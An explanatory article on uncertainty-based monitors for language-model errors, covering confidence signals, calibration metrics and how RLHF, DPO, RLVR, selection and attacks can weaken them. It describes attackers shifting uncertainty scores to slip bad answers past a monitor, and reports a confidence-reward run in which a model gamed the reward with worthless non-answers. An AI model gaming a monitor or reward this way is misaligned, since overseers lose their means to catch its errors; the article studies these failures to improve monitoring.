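# Whether uncertainty-based monitors survive optimization pressure against them

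## What is an uncertainty-based monitor, and what puts pressure on it?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so a reader who doesn't already know the answer usually can't tell which is which. An uncertainty-based monitor is one way to handle this problem. It computes a score for the model's uncertainty about an output, and when the score crosses a threshold, it withholds the answer or passes the question to a stronger model or a person. The monitor doesn't need an answer key while in use, which saves the effort of labeling answers. But the score has to keep tracking correctness, and developers, users and attackers all do things to language models that can change the score without changing the error rate.

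A hospital service might answer staff questions about medicines and give each draft answer a confidence between 0 and 1, where lower confidence means higher uncertainty. Answers at 0.65 or above go straight to the ward, and the rest go to a pharmacist. Some systems have more stages. *LoMASA* (2026) describes an assistant for business sales quotes whose first stage answers two multiple-choice questions about each case, using the probabilities of the option tokens as its confidence. If that confidence is below 0.739 on one question or 0.619 on the other, a second stage reasons for up to 384 tokens and answers again. If the second stage's confidence is below 0.997, the salesperson decides.

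Thresholds like these come from labelled data. Someone marks a set of answers right or wrong, then looks for a cut-off that keeps the error rate among released answers below a target. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) does this with an upper confidence bound on the error rate, which gives a guarantee that holds with high probability for any uncertainty score. But the guarantee only covers answers that resemble the labelled ones. If the developer trains the model further, the old threshold is no longer guaranteed to meet the target until someone labels a new batch.

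### The signals

Most signals start from the probabilities that a model computes as it writes. Given a prompt $x$, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, picks one, and repeats. The product of the probabilities of the picked tokens is the sequence probability of the answer $y$:

$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Sequence probability is a poor score because it falls as answers get longer. An answer of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.95, has a sequence probability of 0.36, and an answer of 100 such tokens has 0.006. The usual remedy is to use the average log-probability per token, or perplexity, which is the exponential of the negative average. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) normalize for length in this way but concede that the practice has little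 theoretical justification. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) consider answers that must be one of a few labels, and divide the probability of the chosen label by the total for all the permitted labels.

Token entropy looks at the whole distribution over the next token, including the tokens that the model did not pick:

$$H_t=-\sum_{v}p(v\mid x,y_{<t})\log p(v\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit (with logarithms to base 2), and a split of 99 to 1 gives 0.08. Averaging over the answer yields one number. Self-certainty, from Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, also uses the whole distribution, but measures how far it lies from a uniform one over the $V$ tokens of the vocabulary:

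$$\text{self-certainty}=-\frac{1}{TV}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\log\big(V\cdot p(v\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

The score is zero when every token is equally likely and grows as the distribution becomes more peaked. Every vocabulary entry has the same weight in the sum, so the score depends heavily on how close to zero the probabilities of the least likely tokens are.

All of these measures mix up two things, doubt about the answer and doubt about the wording. "Paris" and "It's Paris" split the probability between them although nothing is in dispute. Semantic entropy removes the wording. The recipe that Farquhar and colleagues give is to sample several answers to the same question, then group them by meaning, putting two answers together when each entails the other (a second language model judges this), and finally take the entropy of the groups:

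$$SE(x)=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\log P(c\mid x)$$

$P(c\mid x)$ is the summed probability of the answers in group $c$ or, in a simpler version that doesn't need token probabilities, the share of samples in that group. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, illustrate the entropy calculation with a question about the capital of Canada. Four samples that name Toronto twice, Montreal once and Vancouver once form three groups, with an entropy of 1.5 bits. Samples that all mean "Ottawa" form one group, with an entropy of 0. With five samples, entropy can range from 0 to 2.32 bits (*Do small language models know what they don't know?*, 2026).

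But five samples that all mean "Toronto" also score 0. This is a confident error, a wrong answer to which the signal gives high confidence, and Farquhar and colleagues say explicitly that their method does not address such errors. Their method targets answers that change with the random seed, as when a model names the right target of the drug sotorasib on one run and a neighbouring mutation on the next. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) records average log-probability alongside semantic entropy partly because a model may repeat one wrong answer every time and still give its tokens a low probability.

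Another approach is to ask the model for its verbalized confidence, a probability or phrase that it writes in its output. In an example from *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answers 952 − 55 with 897 and adds "61%" or "Medium". The model generates this confidence as text, not from a formula, so it need not match the model's token probabilities.

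Self-evaluation also asks, but reads the probabilities instead of the text. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model its own proposed answer and took the probability it gave to "True". In the version that Xie and colleagues use, the prompt asks whether the answer is correct, and the score is

$$\hat c=\frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes})+p(\text{No})}$$

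with both probabilities read off at the first token of the reply.

A second model can supply the signal instead. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have one model write an answer $\hat y$ and run another, the verifier, over the finished text. Their cross-model perplexity is the verifier's perplexity on words it did not write, with $p_v$ for the verifier's probabilities:

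$$\text{CMP}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_v(\hat y_t\mid x,\hat y_{<t})\Big)$$

In their illustration, Llama-3-8B confidently dates the United States' entry into the Second World War to 1942, and Qwen2.5-7B gives that token a low probability. The same pass also yields the verifier's average token entropy over the answer. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) samples answers from several models and compares their meanings, which takes more compute because every model has to generate answers. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) instead trained the outside judge, a small model fitted on graded answers from seven larger ones. It takes a question and an answer and returns a probability that the answer is right. They did this because several commercial models do not expose token probabilities or internal states.

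An activation probe needs exactly those internal states. While it processes a token, a model computes long lists of numbers, its activations, and a probe is a small classifier that reads a property from them. The probe of Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, is about as simple as a classifier gets:

$$p_i=\sigma(\mathbf w^{\top}\mathbf h_i+b)$$

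where $\mathbf h_i$ is the activation vector at token $i$ in a late layer, $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and $p_i$ is the probability that the token belongs to a made-up name, date or citation. To fit $\mathbf w$ and $b$ they had another language model, with web search, mark the entities in thousands of long answers as supported or unsupported. A probe therefore inherits a dependence that entropy does not have, on labels and on the kind of text that carried them.

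### Calibration and discrimination

A score can be good in two quite separate ways. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers with 80% confidence, 80% are right. The standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

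A perfect ECE is zero. Papers differ in how many bins they use and in whether the bins have equal width or hold equal numbers of answers, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe a more serious problem in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.99, improving its accuracy from 50% to 90% lowers its ECE from 0.49 to 0.09, although its confidence is no more informative than before.

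Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. Its measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so Kadavath and colleagues call it "indifferent to calibration".

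For example, suppose a model gives six answers. Three are wrong, with confidences 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, and three are right, with confidences 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Later training then either maps each confidence $c$ to $0.9+0.1c$ or sets every confidence to 0.99.

| | Before | After $0.9+0.1c$ | All at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.93, 0.95, 0.96 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 |
| Right answers | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 |
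| Flagged at a threshold of 0.65 | all three wrong ones | none | none |
| AUROC | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| ECE (ten bins of equal width) | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

The last two columns look identical to the pharmacist, because no more questions arrive. In the middle column, though, the confidence scores still hold all the information, so moving the threshold to 0.965 restores the original behaviour. Recalibration, which means fitting a correction from confidence to accuracy on labelled answers, would show this. In the last column no threshold helps. Recalibration can map 0.99 to 0.5, which makes the ECE exactly zero, but the monitor remains useless. The ECE is nearly the same in the two cases (0.46 against 0.49), so a paper that reports only a rise in ECE doesn't show whether the monitor needs a new threshold or a new signal.

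### How developers train the model

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the training that follows into supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further to predict the next token on chosen examples, typically instructions with good responses. The loss is the negative log-probability of the example text, and it is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the examples.

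In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's outputs, and a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the same kind of comparison without a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring each against a frozen reference copy of the model. The loss depends only on the gap between the two, so it barely constrains the absolute probability of either answer.

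*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training that replaces the reward model with a function that checks the answer, as is possible in mathematics or code. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives a form in which training maximizes the average of $r(x,y)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the second term penalizes departures from the reference model.

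Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for this. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and gives answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, the advantage $A_i=(r_i-m)/s$, where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two answers in a group of eight are right, each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then pushes the probabilities of the right answers up and those of the wrong answers down.

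The standard forms of RLHF, DPO and RLVR have no term that compares the model's confidence with its accuracy. A right answer gets the same reward whether the model gave it a probability of 0.2 or 0.99.

### Four kinds of pressure

Optimization pressure is any process that changes or selects models or outputs in a way that can shift the monitor's score, whether or not anyone intends it to. The most common kind is training for another goal, such as making an assistant more likeable or better at math. This can affect the monitor because the same weights produce both the answers and the probabilities. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists miscalibration and reduced abstention among the side effects of RLVR.

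A developer may also train on the signal by making confidence part of the reward. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) reports a run that trained a model first for correct answers and then for the confidence reward alone. In the second stage, the reward rose while the responses became much shorter. One output gave a confidence of 0.003 and asked for more context. Because a non-answer is almost certainly wrong, the model's near-zero confidence was accurate, even though its answers had become worthless.

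Selecting responses by an uncertainty signal can weaken a monitor that uses the same signal, even though the model's weights don't change. Kang and colleagues sample up to 64 responses to a question and keep the one with the highest self-certainty, and they warn that spuriously high scores can skew the choice. Suppose the model always gets a certain question wrong, and a monitor's confidence threshold flags 70% of those wrong answers. If a system draws eight independent answers and passes only the most confident one to the monitor, the monitor flags it only when all eight fall below the threshold, which happens with probability $0.7^8$, or about 6%.

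In an attack, someone deliberately alters the prompt, a document the model reads, the training data or the weights, either to get a bad answer past the monitor or to flood the reviewers with good ones. If changing the uncertainty score is enough, the attacker can leave the answer as it is.

These pressures do not affect every signal equally. Further training of the answering model directly changes its token probabilities and shifts the activations that a probe reads. A separate verifier has its own weights, which this training does not change, so the training can affect the verifier's output only by changing the answers it reads.

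### Goodhart's law

The general worry is known as Goodhart's law, after a remark Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. Marilyn Strathern popularized the familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives four mechanisms, after Manheim and Garrabrant, and each has a counterpart in monitoring. In the regressional case, confidence correlates imperfectly with correctness, so the most confident answers are confident partly by chance. In the extremal case, optimization pushes the model into a range where the correlation fitted on ordinary outputs no longer holds. In the causal case, confidence and correctness were correlated because of a third factor, such as easy questions, so forcing confidence up does not improve correctness. In the adversarial case, the monitor is deliberately attacked.

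The mathematics of Goodhart's law doesn't show that every uncertainty score fails under pressure. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the measure as $M=G+\xi$, the goal plus a discrepancy, and study what happens to $G$ among cases where $M$ exceeds a rising threshold. If both parts are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the correlation between $M$ and $G$ fades as the threshold rises, but the goal keeps increasing. They call this benign. In another of their examples, the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are fairly common, and large discrepancies go with poor outcomes. Raising the threshold then drives the goal to its minimum. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) had already found that, when the discrepancy is independent of the goal, the relative thickness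 of their tails determines how harmful the effect is.

The same model works for a monitor. Let $G$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with half of all answers right, and let $M = G + \xi$ be a raw confidence score, where $\xi$ is noise independent of $G$. If $\xi$ is standard normal, about 94% of the answers that score above 3 are right, and the share approaches 100% as the threshold rises. Now suppose $\xi$ has a heavy tail, so that its chance of exceeding $x$ is $1/x^2$ (for $x$ of at least 1). Then 80% of the answers that score above 2 are right, but the share falls to 55% above 10 and 50.5% above 100, approaching the 50% base rate. One has to measure which case fits token entropy or self-evaluation in a given model.

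Even this covers only selection from a fixed population, whereas training changes the population and with it the discrepancy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies the effects of increasing optimization against a reward model, cautions that its curves may break down once models are capable enough to manipulate the measure. The slogan is also about targets, but training for something else can change confidence even when confidence isn't a target. When confidence is the target, the effect depends on how it is scored. A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score for reporting one's true probability, so training on one could in principle improve the signal.

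## How well do confidence signals find errors before anyone optimizes against them?

Judging how much a monitor loses under optimization pressure requires knowing how well its signal worked beforehand. On most question-answering tasks, the better signals reach an AUROC between about 0.7 and 0.85, which is far better than guessing but still misses many errors.

Suppose the hospital service answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong, and the confidences of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.80, a threshold that sends 20% of the right answers to the pharmacist also sends 64% of the wrong ones. The pharmacist checks 287 answers, and 73 of the 713 that go straight to the ward are wrong. The monitor cuts the error rate among unchecked answers from 20% to about 10%, but the pharmacist has to check 29% of all answers. With an AUROC of 0.70, a threshold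 that flags the same share of right answers catches only 46% of the wrong ones.

### Self-evaluation and semantic entropy

Kadavath and colleagues tested self-evaluation on Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. Most of their experiments used models trained only to predict text. Without worked examples in the prompt, the probability a model assigned to its own answers being "True" was typically near 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration a lot, but did much less to help the model rank right answers above wrong ones. Self-evaluation also improved when the model was shown five of its own answers before judging one of them, though this helped less with code and long math solutions.

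Models find it hard to judge their own answers, because they gave the wrong ones a fair probability when they wrote them. Models of every size separated right answers from wrong ones more easily when the answers came from a smaller model.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. Trained on trivia, the 52-billion-parameter version reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can fill in the last word of a passage. Adding LAMBADA and two other tasks to the training data raised the LAMBADA figure to 0.853. A learned signal can therefore fail on kinds of questions it wasn't trained on, even when no one has optimized the model against it.

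Semantic entropy needs no such labels. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions on trivia, biology, Wikipedia facts, Google searches and arithmetic word problems. For each question, they took one answer at a low sampling temperature, which makes the model's choices less random, and marked it right or wrong. Then they sampled ten more answers at a higher temperature and computed the entropy over their meanings. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and dataset. Ordinary entropy, which counts differences in wording as uncertainty, scored 0.691, self-evaluation with worked examples 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal states 0.687.

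The advantage held across model families and sizes, with averages between 0.78 and 0.81. It is less certain with today's models, since self-evaluation improved with model size in the same experiments. Answers can also vary without being wrong. In Kadavath and colleagues' tests on programming problems, the plain entropy of sampled answers became a worse guide to correctness as models grew, because larger models found many different correct programs.

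### Newer open models

Xie and colleagues measured five open models on seven benchmarks. They used the probability of the chosen label where the answers were fixed labels, and self-evaluation for mathematics and trivia. These are their averages:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 78% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85% | 0.810 | 0.116 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 0.749 | 0.256 |
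| Gemma 3 12B | 82% | 0.786 | 0.159 |
| GLM-4 9B | 77% | 0.792 | 0.111 |

The models differ much more in calibration than in discrimination. GLM-4 has the lowest ECE of the five but only the third-best AUROC. The averages also obscure poor calibration on the tasks that matter most for catching invented facts. When the models had to answer TriviaQA's trivia questions from memory, their ECE ranged from 0.18 to 0.41. GLM-4's ECE was 0.315 on these questions, compared with 0.016 on a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage.

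Semantic entropy's results on newer models are slightly lower than those Farquhar and colleagues originally reported. Li and colleagues tested it on untuned copies of Mistral-7B-Instruct, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and got AUROCs from 0.657 to 0.778 across three question sets. But they sampled at a lower temperature, which leaves less variety to measure, and marked the answers differently, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that newer models are harder to monitor.

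### Confident errors

Confidence signals fail to separate some errors from correct answers because the model makes those errors confidently. In a pilot study, Li and colleagues had LLaMA3-8B-Instruct give ten answers each to questions from SQuAD, a dataset built on Wikipedia passages. On about 12% of the questions it got wrong, all ten answers were identical, so semantic entropy was zero.

Taking more samples doesn't solve the problem of errors a model makes consistently. If a model gives the same wrong answer 99% of the time, ten samples will all agree about 90% of the time. A hundred samples would probably include a different answer, but if only one differs, the entropy is still just 0.08 bits. Extra samples give a better estimate of the model's uncertainty, but that uncertainty is low. A higher temperature would make the samples vary more, but it would also do so on questions the model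 answers correctly.

A reviewer might care more about the reverse proportion, the share of unanimous answers that are wrong. A monitor that releases every unanimous answer would release all of these errors. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured this share in *Semantic Energy* for Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B, a model from Baidu. On TriviaQA, 25% of Qwen's unanimous answers and 14% of ERNIE's were wrong. On Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the shares were 44% and 23%.

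Their remedy goes back to the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The conversion keeps only differences between logits. If every candidate token has a low logit, the best of them can still end up with a probability near 1. Semantic Energy therefore groups $n$ sampled answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, but scores a group $C$ by its average negative logit:

$$U(C)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in C}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}z\big(y^{(i)}_t\big)$$

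Here $z$ is the logit of the token that the model picked and $T_i$ is the length of answer $i$. On the unanimous questions, where semantic entropy can do no better than an AUROC of 0.5, this score reached between 0.589 and 0.667, which is some signal but not much to base a release decision on. Over all questions it gained between 3 and 6 points, such as from 0.696 to 0.748 for Qwen on TriviaQA. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the usual training loss does not fix the size of the logits. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so that loss does not ensure that a high logit reflects good knowledge.

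Models sometimes make confident errors on questions they can answer, so not all such errors are gaps in knowledge. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) collected questions that a model consistently got right, then put harmless text in front of them, such as an instruction to be clear and factual. In their main test of such prompts, three base models got about 4% to 11% of these questions wrong. Between 9% and 43% of such errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure (the probability of the first token, its lead over the runner-up, or semantic entropy). A badly placed certainty threshold doesn't explain these results, because they chose the one that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The confident errors also recurred under different prompts more often than other errors did, which suggests that they are not just noise. But Simhi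 and colleagues provoked these errors on purpose, and the rate in ordinary use could be different.

Models also make errors because they learn popular misconceptions from human writing. TruthfulQA tests for these with questions that people often get wrong. On this benchmark, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for classifiers that read the model's activations. The prompt format also matters, since Kadavath and colleagues found their largest models well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the prompt listed the possible answers and the model only had to pick a letter.

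Long answers also complicate error detection, because each sentence a model writes depends on the ones before it. After giving someone a false birthplace, it may add a false school nearby. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the first claim in each run of false claims with those that immediately followed, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The later claims outnumbered the first ones by nearly four to one, and their semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower.

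Chakrabarti explains this through the disagreement between the model and a stronger reference model, $\delta=\log p_M-\log p_O$, where $p_M$ and $p_O$ are their probabilities for a token. Its average square over the model's own choices has two parts:

$$\mathbb E[\delta^2]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_M\,\|\,p_O)^2+\mathrm{Var}[\delta]$$

The model's entropy appears in the formula for the first part, and Chakrabarti argues that a detector using only $p_M$ cannot detect the second. The algebra doesn't quite show that, because the variance also depends on $p_M$ and vanishes if the model puts all its probability on one token. The measured drop in semantic entropy is better evidence, but it covers only false claims. If entropy falls just as much on true claims late in an answer, a threshold that adjusts for position could recover some of the loss.

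### What outsiders can read

Most of these experiments need access that a customer of a commercial model may not have. Semantic Energy needs logits and a probe needs activations, so both require the model's weights. Token entropy and self-certainty need the probability of every token in the vocabulary. Self-evaluation needs less access. Xie and colleagues requested only the 20 most likely tokens at one position, which some providers supply.

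The discrete form of semantic entropy needs only the text of several answers. Farquhar and colleagues developed it because GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, and it performed about as well as the full version. They tested it on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, and it ranked true claims above false ones better than asking GPT-4 about each claim did. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, similarly gives every sample equal weight when likelihoods are missing. An outsider can also run a separate verifier on the finished text.

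Verbalized confidence is the easiest signal to collect, and the one with public figures for flagship models. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), built with the Center for AI Safety, asks 2,500 expert-level questions and has the model write a confidence next to each answer. It reports a root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averages the squares and takes the root. Large gaps therefore count for more than they do in ECE. A reference article on *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Scale AI's results as of 18 February 2026. The last column below, calculated from those results, gives the single confidence that would produce the same error if a model wrote it beside every answer.

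| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Equivalent constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 | 89% |

Newer flagship models have appeared since then, but the table still shows how to read such figures. Gemini's calibration error is 33 points lower than Llama's, but its accuracy is 40 points higher, so better answers alone could account for the whole difference, even if Gemini is no better at expressing uncertainty. Comparing models of similar accuracy is more informative. In Scale AI's results from August 2025, one model with 20% accuracy had a calibration error of 34 and another with 22% accuracy had an error of 72, so similarly accurate models can differ greatly in how much they overstate their confidence.

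The exam probably makes models look worse than they would on everyday questions, because its designers accepted only questions that several leading models of the time had failed (or, for multiple-choice questions, had answered no better than chance). Some of the official answers may also be wrong. The research organisation FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers were incorrect. Calibration error also doesn't measure discrimination, so a model with a high error could still supply a useful monitor.

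### Baselines that already include some pressure

All of these figures for deployed models describe confidence signals after post-training, not in their original state. Xie and colleagues point out that nearly all modern language models finish their training with reinforcement learning. In their five models, confidence tended to drop towards zero where accuracy was low and to jump to almost one once accuracy passed a certain level. Farquhar and colleagues and Li and colleagues also used chat or instruction-tuned models.

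Developers may also train for honesty directly. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, says that honesty and fewer hallucinations were core training objectives for that model, and that honesty included calibration. An AUROC of 0.8 in a released model therefore reflects its developer's training, which may have weakened some signals and strengthened others. Pure language models like those of Kadavath and colleagues are closer to a baseline without this training, but few people use them to answer questions.

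Further optimization pressure could do the most harm through confident errors. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question in 60% of samples and the right answer in the other 40%. The semantic entropy is 0.97 bits, high enough for many monitors to flag the question. A process that rewards low entropy can succeed by moving all the probability to either answer, since both changes bring the entropy to zero. If it just strengthens the more likely answer, the model will always be wrong. The monitor would then stop flagging the question, even though the model's accuracy on it had fallen from 40% to zero.

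## What does training on human preferences do to a model's confidence?

OpenAI's GPT-4 Technical Report (March 2023) plots the model's calibration before and after post-training, which included RLHF. Both plots use multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects. They group the answer letters by the probability GPT-4 gave them and compare each group's probability with the share of its letters that were right. Before post-training, the two matched almost perfectly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. After post-training, the ECE was 0.074.

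Some readers concluded that RLHF had taught the model to exaggerate its confidence. Others objected that the second plot no longer measured the model's estimates at all. Suppose the model estimates that answer A has an 80% chance of being right and answer B a 20% chance. A model trained only to predict text puts about 80% on A, because that is how often it expects A to come next. After RLHF, the same number is the probability that the model chooses to say A. A user who wants one letter is best served if the model always says A, so that probability should be close to 100% even though the model's estimate that A is right is still 80%.

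A little algebra supports the objection. Suppose there are two possible answers, the first has probability $q$ of being right, and the model says it with probability $p$. If only a right answer earns a reward of 1, the expected reward is

$$qp+(1-q)(1-p)$$

This is a straight line in $p$, so whenever $q$ is above one half the best $p$ is 1, whether $q$ is 0.51 or 0.99. Next-token prediction has a different payoff,

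$$q\log p+(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is highest at $p=q$.

The objection shows that the model isn't exaggerating, but it doesn't help a monitor that uses only the output probability. If training reached that optimum, every answer would have a probability of 1 and the monitor's AUROC would be 0.5. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that two later OpenAI models, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4o, returned a confidence of 1.0 on 45.7% and 22.7% of MMLU questions, respectively. No threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones within those groups. The other probabilities were still useful. After a fitted correction, rejecting questions below a chosen confidence kept the error rate close to its target.

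### How a reward changes the probabilities

The penalty for leaving the reference model keeps RLHF from putting all the probability on one answer. RLHF maximizes the same objective as RLVR, except that $r$ is now the reward model's score:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

A larger $\beta$ makes the penalty stronger. To find the best model $\pi$, define a new distribution that multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward:

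$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ just makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence in the second is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. DPO targets the same policy, because its implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, is this formula rearranged, up to a term shared by all answers to a question.

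When two answers $a$ and $b$ compete, $Z$ cancels and the odds between them are

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\,e^{(r_a-r_b)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model is the one from the earlier example, which gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%. If the reward model scores the wrong answer higher by 0.2, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of the wrong answer grow by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. Its probability rises from 60% to 92%, and the semantic entropy drops from 0.97 bits to 0.41. If the reward model had scored the right answer higher by the same margin, the wrong answer's probability would have fallen to 17%. The model becomes much more confident in both cases because the formula doesn't depend on correctness.

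How badly this hurts a monitor depends on whether the reward gap is the same from question to question. Suppose a model answers two questions, one rightly and one wrongly, and on both the reward favours the answer that the model already preferred. With $\beta$ still at 0.1:

| | Confidence in the right answer | Confidence in the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90% | 55% |
| Reward gap of 0.2 on both questions | 98.5% | 90.0% |
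| Gap of 0.05 for the right answer, 0.5 for the wrong one | 93.7% | 99.5% |

If the reward gap is the same on every question, training only rescales the confidence. All the odds grow by the same factor, the right answer stays on top, and a threshold raised from 65% to 93% can flag the same answers as before. If the gaps differ, a wrong answer can overtake the right one, for example when the wrong answer is a popular misconception that people like to read and the right one is dull. A correction based only on the final confidence can't restore the order, because it would need the gap on each question. Unequal gaps can also help: if the reward model tends to give right answers larger gaps, the trained model separates right from wrong better than the reference model did.

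All of this describes the ideal end of training, which a real run only approximates. Xie and colleagues make the stronger prediction that reinforcement learning keeps adding probability to any answer with even a slight advantage until the model is nearly certain. The objective they analyse limits the size of each update but has no penalty for moving away from the reference model, so it corresponds to a $\beta$ near zero. Developers who keep a substantial penalty should see a milder effect.

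### Preference collapse

The formula also explains why a model can become far more one-sided than its annotators. Reward models usually learn by treating the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$ as $\sigma(r_a-r_b)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. A reward gap of 0.2 then represents a near-even split of 55 to 45. But if the reference model gives both answers equal probability and $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained model gives the slightly preferred answer 88%. It would reproduce the annotators' split only if $\beta$ were 1, and even then the probability would reflect how many people prefer an answer rather than how likely it is to be correct. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) traces this bias to the KL penalty and calls the extreme case preference collapse.

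Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that the collapse spreads to questions outside the preference data. A model that has learned to put nearly all its probability on one of two responses does the same with the letters A to D, whether or not the letter is right. They tested four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, one trained with RLHF and three with DPO. On a mixture of general, medical and elementary science questions, the models got 43% to 63% right, with ECEs between 0.14 and 0.20. (Further fine-tuning on such questions brought the ECEs down to between 0.02 and 0.07.)

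Xiao and colleagues found overconfidence after both RLHF and DPO, but their results don't establish how common it is. They call the problem universal, yet they chose these four models for their notably poor calibration, and they mention that Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B was decently calibrated in their tests.

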